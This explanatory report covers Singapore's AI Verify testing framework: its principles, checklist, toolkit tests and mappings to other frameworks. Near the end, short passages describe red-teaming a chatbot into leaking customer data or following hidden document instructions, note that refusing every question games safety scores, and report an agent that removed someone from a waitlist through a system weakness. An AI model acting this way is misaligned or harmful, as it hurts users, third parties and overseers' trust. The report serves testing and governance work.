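# AI Verify: Singapore's AI testing framework and its eleven governance principles

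## What AI Verify is and what its eleven principles ask

AI Verify is a voluntary framework from Singapore that an organisation can use to assess one of its AI systems against eleven principles of AI governance, including fairness, security and accountability. It consists of a checklist (the testing framework) and open-source software (the toolkit) that runs technical tests on some kinds of model. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a statutory board of the Singapore government, developed both with the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the country's data protection regulator. By statute, IMDA itself serves as the PDPC, according to a footnote in PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020).

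The checklist is for companies that build or use AI applications, their compliance teams and outside auditors. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, the scheme's official web page, also lists policymakers and standards bodies that want a reference. At the launch, the government presented AI Verify as a way for companies to show customers and partners that a system performs as they claim. The announcement, the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), also says that AI Verify defines no ethical standards and that a system that has gone through it may still be biased or unsafe.

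AI Verify divides each principle into outcomes and each outcome into numbered processes. For each process, it specifies the evidence that would show the organisation had carried it out. Under process 3.4.1, for instance, the organisation logs all of a model's inputs and outputs, and the log serves as the evidence.

### From guidance to a checklist

Singapore began by giving organisations advice on governing AI. PDPC released its Model AI Governance Framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019 and a second edition there a year later. Its two guiding principles are that decisions involving AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should be human-centric. The practical recommendations cover internal governance, the degree of human involvement in a decision, operations such as data management, and communication with stakeholders. PDPC compiled existing ethical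 principles in an annex and turned the common ones into practices, deliberately adding no new principles of its own. A companion guide let organisations compare their general AI practices with this advice, but this did not test particular systems.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, an explainer from a data protection think tank, links the move to testing with the European Commission's February 2020 plans for binding AI rules that could reach companies outside Europe. PDPC kept its light touch but expected closer oversight of AI and more demand for evidence that systems deserve trust. Singapore is also small, and the think tank describes it as likely to be a "price-taker" in AI regulation. A checklist built from principles that larger jurisdictions already accept suits such a country.

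The first outline appeared on 14 July 2021 as PDPC's *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021). MVP stands for minimum viable product, a first version with just enough in it for early users to try. It had twelve principles in four areas:

- how a model reaches a decision: explainability, repeatability, reproducibility
- safety and resilience: safety, security, robustness
- fairness: fairness, data governance
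- management and oversight: accountability, transparency, human agency and oversight, inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being

PDPC also planned to include thresholds, or acceptable values for each measurement, but acknowledged that nobody had yet set them for most measurements. The current framework does not list thresholds among its elements.

By the time Singapore launched the pilot version on 25 May 2022, IMDA and PDPC had reduced the twelve principles of 2021 to eleven by merging repeatability and reproducibility. Repeatability had meant that someone could replicate a system's results, and reproducibility that an independent third party could. IMDA and PDPC had also moved transparency out of management and oversight into an area of its own, which increased the number of areas from four to five.

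Accounts of the AI Verify pilot give either eight or eleven principles because IMDA had named eleven but had not yet written checks for three of them. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes checks on eight. The Future of Privacy Forum counts eleven but marks the three without checks (security, data governance and inclusive growth) "Presently NA".

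iTnews Asia's *IMDA sets up AI Verify Foundation* reported that more than 50 companies took an interest in the pilot. On 7 June 2023 IMDA published the framework and toolkit as open source and launched the AI Verify Foundation to look after them. MLex's *Singapore publishes testing report, starter kit for generative AI apps* (2025) describes the Foundation as a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA. Its launch notice names seven premier members: IMDA, Aicadium (an AI centre owned by the state investor Temasek), IBM, Microsoft, Google, Red Hat and Salesforce. Several of these companies sell the kind of system the checklist covers.

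At that point, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) still separated the three unfinished principles from the other eight, and the toolkit could not test generative AI, which produces text or images. The gaps had closed by January 2024. The checklist text in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Annex Crosswalk Combined with Description from AI Verify Process Checklist* (2024) has items for all eleven principles. It also has a twelfth heading, "Organizational Considerations", which contained only a note that it was in development and was later dropped.

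IMDA released the current version of the framework on 29 May 2025, mainly to cover generative AI. The 2024 text had the same passage on data quality under both reproducibility and data governance, and the new version keeps it only under data governance. It also moves checks on a deployed model's ongoing performance from reproducibility to robustness. In October 2026, IMDA announced two related measures outside the framework: a guide to testing AI agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

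### The eleven principles

The definitions below come from IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* (2025). To help distinguish them, this section uses a hypothetical bank that approves or refuses personal loans with a model that predicts from income, debts and payment history whether an applicant will repay. Under the framework, this is traditional AI because the model predicts or classifies rather than generating content.

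Transparency means disclosure to the people a system affects. The bank tells applicants that it uses AI, what the model is for, what its limits are and what happens to their personal data. Under process 1.1.4, it also tells them which factors led to a decision and whether an automated system made all or part of it.

IMDA defines explainability as the "ability to assess the factors that led to the AI system's decision", along with the system's overall behaviour and its implications. The explanation is mainly for the people who use the system to make or carry out a decision, in this case loan officers. Under process 2.1.1, the bank calculates how much each input, such as income or existing debt, contributed to the model's output.

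A bank can satisfy explainability and fail transparency if its analysts know that the model rejected an application because of a short employment record, but the applicant gets only a form letter. The reverse case is less clear-cut than the definitions suggest. A bank might disclose that it uses AI and publish the model's error rates without knowing why the model refused anyone. It could complete most of the transparency processes but not 1.1.4, because it cannot tell applicants about factors it does not know.

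IMDA concedes that it may be impossible to explain a black-box model, one whose workings nobody can readily follow, and in that case it relies on accountability and open communication instead. Under Process 2.2.1, the bank then records why it chose the less explainable model, what the risks are and what it gave up. Oddly, IMDA gives foundation models with open weights (large general-purpose models whose parameters anyone can download) as an example of AI that better explains its output. Researchers can study these parameters, but a loan officer can't learn from them why an application was refused.

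Reproducibility combines the two ideas merged in 2022. The system should do its job consistently under stated conditions, and an independent party should get the same results from similar inputs. Most of its processes involve recording which code version, data and settings were used. They also include the log in process 3.4.1, which for the bank would show whether a loan officer accepted or overruled the model's recommendation. If an applicant complains eight months later, the bank can find the model version that scored the application and run it again. The 2025 text is looser than the older checklist on one point, because the test is now whether repeated outputs fall within limits that the system's owner accepts, rather than whether the same input gives the same output. Generative models often answer the same prompt differently, so many of them would have failed under the old wording.

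Readers are most likely to confuse safety, security and robustness. The safety principle is that AI should not cause people harm, "particularly physical harm", and that the organisation should reduce any remaining risk to a tolerable level. Under process 4.2.1, the bank assesses in writing how likely and how severe harm from its model could be and how involved people are in the decisions, then submits the assessment to whoever is accountable for the system. The emphasis on physical harm fits a loan model badly, because the typical harms are loans that borrowers cannot repay and refusals of credit that they should have received.

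Security means preventing unauthorised people from reading, altering, destroying or disrupting the system, its data or the infrastructure around it. For example, process 5.7.1 covers access controls, monitoring and firewalls where the model runs.

A robust system should withstand manipulation and keep working acceptably when it receives input its builders didn't expect. In process 6.1.1, the bank measures the model's accuracy, adds noise to the test data, and measures accuracy again.

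Suppose the bank's model is secure, so no outsider can see the applicants' files or change the approval cut-off. It is still not robust if its predictions go wrong when a broker works out which answers raise a score and coaches clients to give them, or when a recession makes last year's incomes a poor guide to this year's. A second bank's model copes with both but is not secure, because a former employee's password still opens the database. A third bank's model is secure and robust, and it correctly predicts who will repay. But it is unsafe because some of the people it approves will repay by going without medicine, a harm that no amount of noise in the test data would reveal.

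The security and robustness principles overlap on attacks. Under process 5.10.1, the bank monitors incoming queries for possible attacks, and under process 6.6.2, it monitors the frequency and pattern of requests for suspicious use. The bank could probably use one log for both.

Fairness means no "unintended and inappropriate discrimination against individuals or groups". Under the narrower 2021 definition, a system was fair if it made the same decision after an attribute such as the applicant's sex was changed. That test remains as one process (7.3.1), but the owner now chooses what fairness means for the particular application. Under process 7.5.1, the bank picks its measure, and the accompanying list offers twelve. Under process 7.1.1, it compares error rates between groups. For example, the bank might compare the share of creditworthy women the model refused with the share of creditworthy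 men it refused. It can only estimate these shares, because it doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Data governance covers the quality of data, its lineage (where it came from and what was done to it) and compliance with the law. Under process 8.2.1, for instance, the bank keeps a record of how it collected its data, who labelled it and how it has changed since. A bank can do all of this properly and still fail on fairness. Its lending records may be accurate, lawful and traceable, but show that branch managers turned down people from certain districts for thirty years. A model trained on those records may repeat the pattern.

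Privacy is not one of the eleven principles, although a data protection regulator helped to write the list. It is covered mainly in seven processes. Two are under transparency, where 1.3.1 is about aligning with data protection law and 1.4.1 is about publishing a privacy policy. The other five are under data governance (8.1.1, 8.2.1, 8.3.1, 8.3.2 and 8.5.1) and range from consent and retention to personal information that leaks into generated text. Security and accountability mention privacy briefly. Privacy probably has no separate principle because Singapore already has a data protection act, and several of these processes have the organisation show that it follows such laws. But a reader who wants to know how the bank's model handles privacy has to look in different parts of the checklist.

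Under the accountability principle, the bank should have structures and named people responsible for the system's proper working. Process 9.5.2 suggests a governance committee with members from data science, technology, risk and product. Human agency and oversight concerns whether a person can step in, and its definition includes control measures "with humans-in-the-loop at the appropriate juncture". Under process 10.3.1, the bank defines whether that person makes each decision with the model's advice (in the loop), supervises and takes over when needed (over the loop), or leaves the decisions to the system (out of the loop). Under 10.3.2, it considers having the model pass uncertain cases to a loan officer. A bank with an excellent committee, full minutes and a responsible executive has accountability, but it lacks oversight if its loan officers cannot reverse a refusal that they can see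 is wrong.

The eleventh principle, inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being, describes the potential of trustworthy AI to contribute to prosperity for individuals, society and the planet, whereas the other ten describe properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. It is hard to say what a single loan model would have to do to fall short of this principle. Its processes are more modest. The bank considers the model's effects on the environment, such as energy and water use (11.1.1), and on people, such as jobs and skills (11.2.1), in both cases "where applicable".

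### An uneven checklist

Of the 112 numbered processes in the 2025 document, 94 apply to both traditional and generative AI, eight only to traditional AI and ten only to generative AI. The table gives the count for each principle. The last column gives the counts for an earlier edition of the toolkit, taken from AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist*. The checklist seems to leave out the technical tests, so the comparison is rough.

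| Principle | All processes, 2025 | Traditional AI | Generative AI | Earlier toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 13 | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Explainability | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reproducibility | 12 | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| Safety | 17 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| Security | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Robustness | 10 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Fairness | 11 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Data governance | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Accountability | 16 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
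| Human agency and oversight | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Inclusive growth and well-being | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 112 | 102 | 104 | 85 |

Safety has the most processes, with 17, while explainability and inclusive growth have two each. Six of the safety processes don't apply to the bank because they concern generated content and similar matters. The bank's longest list is therefore accountability, with 16 of its 102 processes, twice as many as that principle had in the earlier toolkit.

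These numbers are a poor guide to what matters or to how much work a principle involves. Processes 6.3.1 and 6.4.1, both under robustness, have the same instruction and the same evidence. Both call for documenting the intended uses, risks and limitations, for example in a model card (a short description of a model and its performance), so one model card completes both. Process 9.10.1 includes a programme of outreach, user studies and feedback in a single item. A bank's report of "90 of 102 complete" would therefore be of little use unless it also listed the twelve missing processes.

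The labels for traditional and generative AI also need some caution. Consulting affected communities about what fairness means (7.7.1) is labelled for traditional AI only, which is one reason fairness has only six processes for a generative system. Yet IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which matches the checklist to American guidance on generative AI, cites 7.7.1 several times. A company with a chatbot would therefore do well to consider 7.7.1 despite its label.

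The interactive checklist on the AI Verify Foundation's website has a different total, 106 checks. Its counts match those in the generative AI column for seven of the eleven principles, so it is probably the generative version. It has 15 checks for transparency, four for data governance, 14 for accountability and six for inclusive growth. Anyone comparing two AI Verify assessments should first find out which edition each organisation filled in.

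## How a principle is checked: documents and technical tests

Process 10.1.1, a typical item, belongs to the principle of human agency and oversight. Its outcome (10.1) is a strategy for independent oversight of how the organisation develops and deploys AI. Whoever reviews a model should not be the person who trains or deploys it, although the same person may train and deploy it. As evidence, the hypothetical bank needs internal documentation of its strategy, such as a log or register. Someone at the bank then ticks "yes", "no" or "N/A" and can explain the answer in a box headed "elaboration".

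The evidence required here may not show that the process was followed. A memo assigning all model reviews to the risk team would probably be accepted, even if the data scientist who trained the loan model also approved it. A log of actual reviews would show this, but it is only one example of acceptable evidence. A company can also answer "N/A" without giving a reason, because elaboration is required only "if necessary".

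The *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* labels only five of its 112 processes "technical testing": 2.1.1 (explainability), 4.1.1 (safety), 6.1.1 (robustness), and 7.1.1 and 7.2.1 (fairness). Processes 2.1.1, 6.1.1 and 7.1.1 apply to the bank's loan model, while 4.1.1, 6.1.1 and 7.2.1 apply to a chatbot.

The other 107 processes rely on documents, some of which record measurements. IMDA describes the evidence for 22 of these processes as "internal documentation of physical testing". Under one of them, 3.12.1, a bank that buys a model runs its own test data through it to check the vendor's accuracy claim. IMDA also uses the phrase for version control of source code (3.1.1), which few people would call a test.

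### The toolkit

The bank can run its three technical tests with the AI Verify toolkit. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes them as black-box tests, in which the software feeds data into the model and analyses the output without inspecting the model's inner workings. The user supplies the model, a test dataset, the ground truth (here, which borrowers repaid) and a background dataset that represents the population, according to the foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide*.

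AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* noted in 2023 that the toolkit worked only with supervised-learning models, which learn from examples with known answers. Version 2.0 accepts models that work on tables or images, and the Foundation has a separate tool, Project Moonshot, for generative AI.

The toolkit combines test results and checklist answers in a report. AI Verify Foundation's *Introduction* to version 2.0 says that users can choose a standard template, which fixes the tests and checks to include, or design their own report, so a customer who receives a custom report can't assume that it covers everything. The documentation for version 2.0 still refers to the 85 criteria of the earlier checklist, so the bank might need the Excel version to work through the 2025 checklist.

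### Fairness: the choice of measure

Suppose the loan model scores 1,000 applicants, 500 from each of two groups, and the bank knows who would repay. In group A, 300 would repay, and the model approves 270 of them and 30 of the 200 who would not. In group B, 200 would repay, and the model approves 180 of them and 45 of the 300 who would not.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate: share of those who would repay that the model refuses | 30 of 300 = 10% | 20 of 200 = 10% |
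| False positive rate: share of those who would not repay that it approves | 30 of 200 = 15% | 45 of 300 = 15% |
| Approval rate | 300 of 500 = 60% | 225 of 500 = 45% |
| Positive predictive value: share of approved applicants who repay | 270 of 300 = 90% | 180 of 225 = 80% |
| False omission rate: share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 30 of 200 = 15% | 20 of 275 = 7% |

A bank can report perfect equality by choosing either of the first two measures. If it reports approval rates, group B does worse, with a rate 0.75 times that of group A. Group A does worse on the false omission rate, because its refused applicants are twice as likely as group B's to have been good customers.

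The bank cannot tune all these differences away, because 60% of group A would repay and only 40% of group B. Let p be the share of a group who would repay, t the share of those people whom the model approves, and f the share of the others whom it approves. The positive predictive value is then:

tp ÷ (tp + f(1 − p))

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.15 in both groups, this gives 90% when p is 0.6 and 80% when p is 0.4. To equalize approval rates by approving 300 people in group B, the bank would have to lend to at least 100 who would not repay, which would raise that group's false positive rate from 15% to at least 33%. It could instead cut group A to 225 approvals, but then it would refuse at least 75 people in that group who would have repaid.

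The bank chooses its own measure, so it also decides which of these results appears in the report. Process 7.5.1 limits this freedom somewhat, because the bank documents how it chose the measure and can use a decision tree to choose it. Without that record, an outsider can't tell whether the bank chose its measure on principle or calculated all of them and reported the most flattering result.

AI Verify Foundation lists eight fairness measures for the toolkit, which form four pairs. The two measures in each pair add up to 100%, as the true positive rate and the false negative rate do. Which of the two a bank reports can still affect how large a disparity seems. If 90% of approved applicants in group A repay their loans and 80% in group B do, the default rates are 10% and 20%. The gap is ten percentage points either way. As a ratio, though, group B's repayment rate is 0.89 times group A's,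 which sounds like a minor difference, while its default rate is double. The eight measures don't include disparate impact, which compares approval rates, even though the checklist lists it.

A model can also pass a test on each characteristic separately but fail on a combination of them. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review of AI governance tools for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, uses the researchers' term "fairness gerrymandering" for this. For example, a bank's model might assess equal numbers of creditworthy younger women, older women, younger men and older men, and refuse 5% of the younger women and older men but 15% of the older women and younger men. Its false negative rate would then be 10% for women, men, younger people and older people. The bank would find the problem only if it tested the four subgroups.

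Kaye and Dixon also criticise tools that build in a fixed ratio. Under American employment guidelines from 1978, selecting one group at less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The loan model's ratio of 0.75 would fall below that threshold. But regulators wrote the rule for hiring in the United States, and in June 2023 the chair of the agency that applies it described it as only a check, because smaller differences can also amount to discrimination. Software developers have still coded the four-fifths threshold into fairness tools for other purposes and countries. In Singapore, Kaye and Dixon found the rule in guidance from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, and did not attribute it to AI Verify. The AI Verify checklist names disparate impact as one possible measure and sets no cut-off for it.

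### Robustness: accuracy after noise

In the example, the model approves 450 applicants who would repay and refuses 425 who would not. It is therefore right about 875 of the 1,000 applicants, an accuracy of 87.5%. Suppose accuracy falls to 81% when the bank adds noise under process 6.1.1, perhaps by changing each income slightly. The checklist doesn't specify how much noise to add or how large a drop is acceptable.

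The kind of noise also affects how to interpret the accuracy figure. For tabular data, the toolkit uses a boundary attack, which searches for small changes to an input that reverse the model's decision. This is a harsher test than random typing errors in an application form, so an accuracy of 81% might be reassuring after a boundary attack but would be worrying after a few random typing errors. For images, the toolkit applies corruptions such as blur.

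A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which group the extra errors affect. The fall from 87.5% to 81% means 65 fewer correct decisions. If all 65 involved group B, its accuracy would drop from 87% to 74%, while group A's would stay at 88%. The bank would learn this only by combining the robustness and fairness tests, which are separate items on the checklist.

### Explainability: dividing up a score

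The toolkit has three methods for process 2.1.1, the analysis of each input's contribution. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input, such as income, varies while the others keep their usual spread. Accumulated local effects add up the changes in prediction over many small steps in income, which avoids some unrealistic combinations of inputs. SHAP uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 to measure each player's contribution to a team's result.

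Suppose an applicant's score depends on income and credit history. The model's score is 0.40 with neither input (the baseline), 0.60 with income alone, 0.50 with credit history alone, and 0.80 with both. The task is to divide the 0.40 increase from the baseline between the two inputs.

Income adds 0.20 if it comes first (0.60 − 0.40) and 0.30 if it comes second (0.80 − 0.50). Its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Credit history adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.40, as they should. For n inputs, the general formula for the value of input i is:

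φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score from those inputs alone.

A real model usually can't produce a score from income alone because it needs a value for every input. SHAP therefore fills the gaps with values from other people's records. AI Verify Foundation's *SHAP Toolbox* describes a plugin that lets the user choose this background data and how many records to sample, with 25 as the example. The choice of background data affects the explanation, so an income that raises an applicant's score when compared with average earners might lower it when compared with wealthy ones.

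The plugin can explain either the whole dataset or a single record chosen at random. This helps the bank's analysts see how the model behaves, but it is less useful to a loan officer who has to explain a particular refusal.

Kaye and Dixon call SHAP and LIME, a related method, popular but faulty, partly because both approximate complicated models with simpler ones and can therefore mislead. SHAP's results also depend on which inputs the analyst treats as separate players. For example, if the bank enters monthly and annual income separately, SHAP may split the credit between them, making each look less important than income really is. Kaye and Dixon also cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools couldn't accurately describe what the values meant. *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy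 professionals, reports that six of the 18 national government tools in the review mentioned SHAP or LIME.

AI Verify was one of the tools that used SHAP, and version 2.0 still does. IMDA had reason to know SHAP's limits because, as Kaye and Dixon point out, a July 2022 report on a project that Meta ran with IMDA and PDPC noted "several drawbacks of SHAP".

The numbers in the loan example are easy to misread. Credit history has a value of 0.15, but removing credit history when income is already in the model would lower the applicant's score by 0.20. The value also doesn't show that a better credit history would cause anyone to repay. SHAP is worth running because it can reveal that a model relies heavily on an input it shouldn't use, but the bank shouldn't pass the values on to applicants as advice.

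### Benchmarks and red teams for generative AI

A chatbot that uses a large language model (LLM) to answer questions about loans has no simple list of right and wrong decisions to compare, so its owner uses benchmarking and red-teaming for processes 4.1.1 and 7.2.1. Project Moonshot, the Foundation's open-source tool, supports both methods. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (January 2026) gives the most detailed guidance on how to use them.

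IMDA compares a benchmark to an exam, with a set of prompts as the question paper, a metric as the marking scale and an evaluator as the marker. The evaluator may be a simple rule, a person or another language model. Language models can mark thousands of free-text answers, but they may give the same answer different marks on different runs or favour longer answers, so IMDA advises having experts check a sample.

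In red-teaming, testers adapt their questions to the chatbot's answers, looking for weaknesses that a fixed set of questions would miss. A tester might pose as a bank employee and, over ten messages, get the chatbot to reveal another customer's details. IMDA also counts asking harmless but confusing questions as red-teaming, since ordinary customers ask those too.

The starter kit covers five risks:

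- **Hallucination and inaccuracy:** the chatbot invents an interest rate.
- **Bias in decision making:** an application that recommends loans changes its recommendation when the tester changes only the applicant's sex.
- **Undesirable content:** the chatbot produces something hateful or illegal.
- **Data leakage:** it reveals customer records or its own confidential instructions.
- **Adversarial prompts:** someone gets round its safeguards, either directly or through instructions hidden in a document that it reads.

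When testing for undesirable content and data leakage, testers also check whether the chatbot is still helpful, because one that refuses every question would otherwise get an excellent score.

Testers check the application's output first, then its components. A chatbot may quote the correct early-repayment fee even though its search function retrieved a document about car insurance. An output test would pass this answer, but a test of the search function would find the fault before it led to a wrong answer.

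Moonshot packages some of these tests for reuse. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains that users run them by connecting the application and entering an access key. The package in AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* follows an earlier version of the kit, which covered only four risks and left out bias in decision making. IMDA recommends no standard benchmark for bias or data leakage, because both depend too much on what the application does and which data it can access. In January 2026, IMDA was also still developing its benchmarks for Singapore's facts, law and social context.

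Small benchmarks miss rare failures. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broader one. A chatbot that fails on 1% of prompts has about a 60% chance of passing all 50. If failures are independent, detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. IMDA estimates roughly 10,000, which would give only about a 63% chance of seeing even one failure.

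### Testing what an agent does

An AI agent carries out tasks with little supervision, so it may reach a good result by a bad method. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that was assigned to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test of the outcome alone could have missed this.

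The starter kit for agents that IMDA announced on 14 October 2026 therefore covers how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself. According to Chee, testers look at which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and what it decided along the way. They also check whether it took wrong or unauthorised actions, kept within its permissions and triggered the safeguards that should have stopped it. Much of this involves analysing activity logs. If the bank let an agent handle loan applications, the agent could make a correct decision and still fail such a test because it had reached that decision by opening the applicant's medical insurance file without permission.

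### No pass mark

AI Verify sets no ethical standard, and the Foundation wrote in its 2023 leaflet that there is "no pass or fail". A "yes" beside a technical test shows that the bank ran it and documented the results. If the model refused 10% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 40% in another, the bank could still truthfully answer "yes" to 7.1.1.

IMDA has a reasonable argument for not setting numerical thresholds. It points out in the January starter kit that a medical diagnosis application needs to be more accurate than one for general customer enquiries, and it leaves each organisation to set its own threshold. The history of the four-fifths rule supports this approach, since it shows that a single number can be adopted far beyond the setting that justified it.

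The weakness is that a company can see its results and then decide they are good enough. The starter kit guards against this by making thresholds part of step one, before any testing. The main checklist has no such sequence, and under 4.1.1, for example, the relevant managers decide whether the scores are acceptable after testing.

Some checklist items depend on the bank having set thresholds for a system in use. Under 7.9.1, the bank monitors breaches of its fairness thresholds. The evidence for 6.7.1 can include pausing a system that crosses a performance threshold and reviewing the decisions it made in the meantime. If a live loan model's accuracy slips to 81%, the bank can keep using it as normal under an 80% minimum, but under an 85% minimum it may have to stop using the model and reopen old applications.

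## What the mappings to OECD, EU, NIST and ISO documents show

AI Verify Foundation describes its checklist as consistent with AI governance frameworks from the European Union, the United States and the OECD. The foundation also lists four documents to which the checklist is "mapped": two from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI.

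Frameworks can be consistent just because their principles are similar. A mapping is more specific because it matches their individual items in a table called a crosswalk. Neither consistency nor a mapping means that completing AI Verify satisfies the other framework, although a customer who reads "Aligned with Global Standards" on the AI Verify Foundation website could easily think it does.

| Document | Similar principles? | Items matched? | Does completing AI Verify satisfy it? |
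|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Yes | None listed | No, they have no compliance test |
| EU ethics guidelines (2019) | Yes | None listed | No, they are voluntary and have their own checklist |
| EU AI Act | Partly | None listed | No, it is binding law with its own procedures |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Yes | Yes, with the 2023 numbering | No, it is voluntary guidance |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Yes | Yes, with the 2025 numbering | No, it is voluntary guidance |
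| ISO/IEC 42001 | Partly | Only its Annex A | No, certification needs a separate audit |

### Shared principles: the OECD and the EU

The closest resemblance is between AI Verify's eleventh principle and the OECD's principle on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, which IMDA copied almost word for word. The eleventh principle reads so differently from the other ten because its definition in the *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* is the OECD's commentary, including the opening words "This Principle highlights the potential". The paragraph below the definition repeats the OECD's 2019 list of goals, such as reducing inequalities and protecting natural environments. The OECD added environmental sustainability to the end of that list in 2024, but IMDA's 2025 text keeps the older ending.

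The checks are much weaker than the wording. One of the OECD's goals is to advance the inclusion of underrepresented populations. If the hypothetical bank's loan model turns down nearly everyone who has never borrowed before, process 11.2.1 requires the bank to document this effect, but not to approve any additional loans.

The OECD also has a principle on human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. AI Verify has no equivalent, though it covers fairness, which the OECD places under that principle.

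The EU's 2019 guidelines came from a group of independent experts whom the European Commission had appointed. Their seven requirements cover most of the same ground as AI Verify's eleven principles:

| EU requirement | Closest AI Verify principles |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human agency and oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Safety, security, robustness, reproducibility |
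| Privacy and data governance | Data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency, explainability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The EU experts listed seven requirements and AI Verify lists eleven principles mostly because the two group topics differently. For example, the EU experts put security and reproducibility under technical robustness, and explainability under transparency. But they included accessibility for people with disabilities under fairness, whereas AI Verify mentions people with disabilities only as an example of whom to consult about what fairness means.

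### Why this is not conformity with the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's binding regulation on AI, repeats the seven requirements in its preamble as non-binding principles. Its enforceable duties are separate and depend largely on what a system is for. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the loan model would probably be subject to the strictest duties for permitted systems if the bank used it on customers in the EU.

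The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, prepare prescribed technical documentation, assess its conformity with the Act, sign a declaration and register the system in an EU database. For credit scoring, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, much as it would with AI Verify. But it is then legally responsible for the result, and for a breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

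The bank could reuse some of its AI Verify evidence, but it would have to check each item against the law. For instance, process 3.4.1 calls for keeping logs for "a reasonable duration", while the Act generally sets a minimum of six months. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards are legally presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. AI Verify is not a harmonised standard, and IMDA warns at the end of the checklist that it is not an authoritative statement of the law.

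The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A guide written in 2024 may therefore be out of date, and a lender can find its deadline in the current text of the Act.

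### NIST: a crosswalk that no longer fits

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any industry. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework and The U.S* describes its four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's attitude to risk. The bank decides who may approve a loan model.
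- **Map** establishes the context, including who will use the system and whom it will affect. The bank finds that many applicants have short credit histories.
- **Measure** covers analysing and tracking the risks. The bank calculates how often the model wrongly refuses these applicants.
- **Manage** means setting priorities and committing resources to deal with the risks. The bank pays for loan officers to review these cases.

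NIST divides the functions into 19 categories. In October 2023, NIST and IMDA published a crosswalk that matches each category to items in AI Verify. They left out the technical tests because NIST's framework has no testing software to match them with. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the test results can still help a company carry out actions that NIST suggests.

The first category, GOVERN 1, covers transparent and effective policies and practices for managing AI risk across the organisation. The table from NIST (2023) matches it to 17 items from eight of AI Verify's principles and from the unfinished twelfth heading, "Organisational Considerations". The table lists the items only by number, so a reader has to look each one up.

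IMDA renumbered the checklist in 2025, and those numbers now mostly lead to the wrong steps. Future of Privacy Forum's *Annex* (2024) preserves the old text, which makes it possible to compare the two versions. Here are six of the 17 items:

| Number in the 2023 crosswalk | What it meant then | What it means in the 2025 checklist | Where the old step is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1 | Follow data protection guidelines | Write a policy on communicating with consumers | 1.3.1 |
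| 3.14.1 | Keep monitoring a live model | No such number | 6.7.1 |
| 4.1.1 | Assess how serious the system's risks are | Benchmark and red-team generative AI | 4.2.1 |
| 6.1.1 | Keep data current and representative | Measure accuracy with and without noise | 6.2.1 |
| 8.3.1 | Check data practices against regulations | Much the same, with more detail | 8.3.1 |
| 10.1.2 | Organise information for different users | No such number | 10.2.2 |

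Of the 17 numbers, only 8.3.1 still matches the 2025 checklist. Three (3.14.1, 10.1.2 and 12.1) no longer exist, and the other 13 now belong to different steps. A reader who compares the 2023 table with the 2025 checklist would wrongly conclude that GOVERN 1, a category about policies, corresponds to three of the checklist's five technical tests, which NIST and IMDA deliberately left out of the mapping.

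In the crosswalk, NIST and IMDA matched some American guidance to checks that had not yet been written. Six of the 19 rows cite items under the twelfth heading, and at least three of those items (12.1, 12.2 and 12.3) still had no text in January 2024.

### The 2025 crosswalk for generative AI

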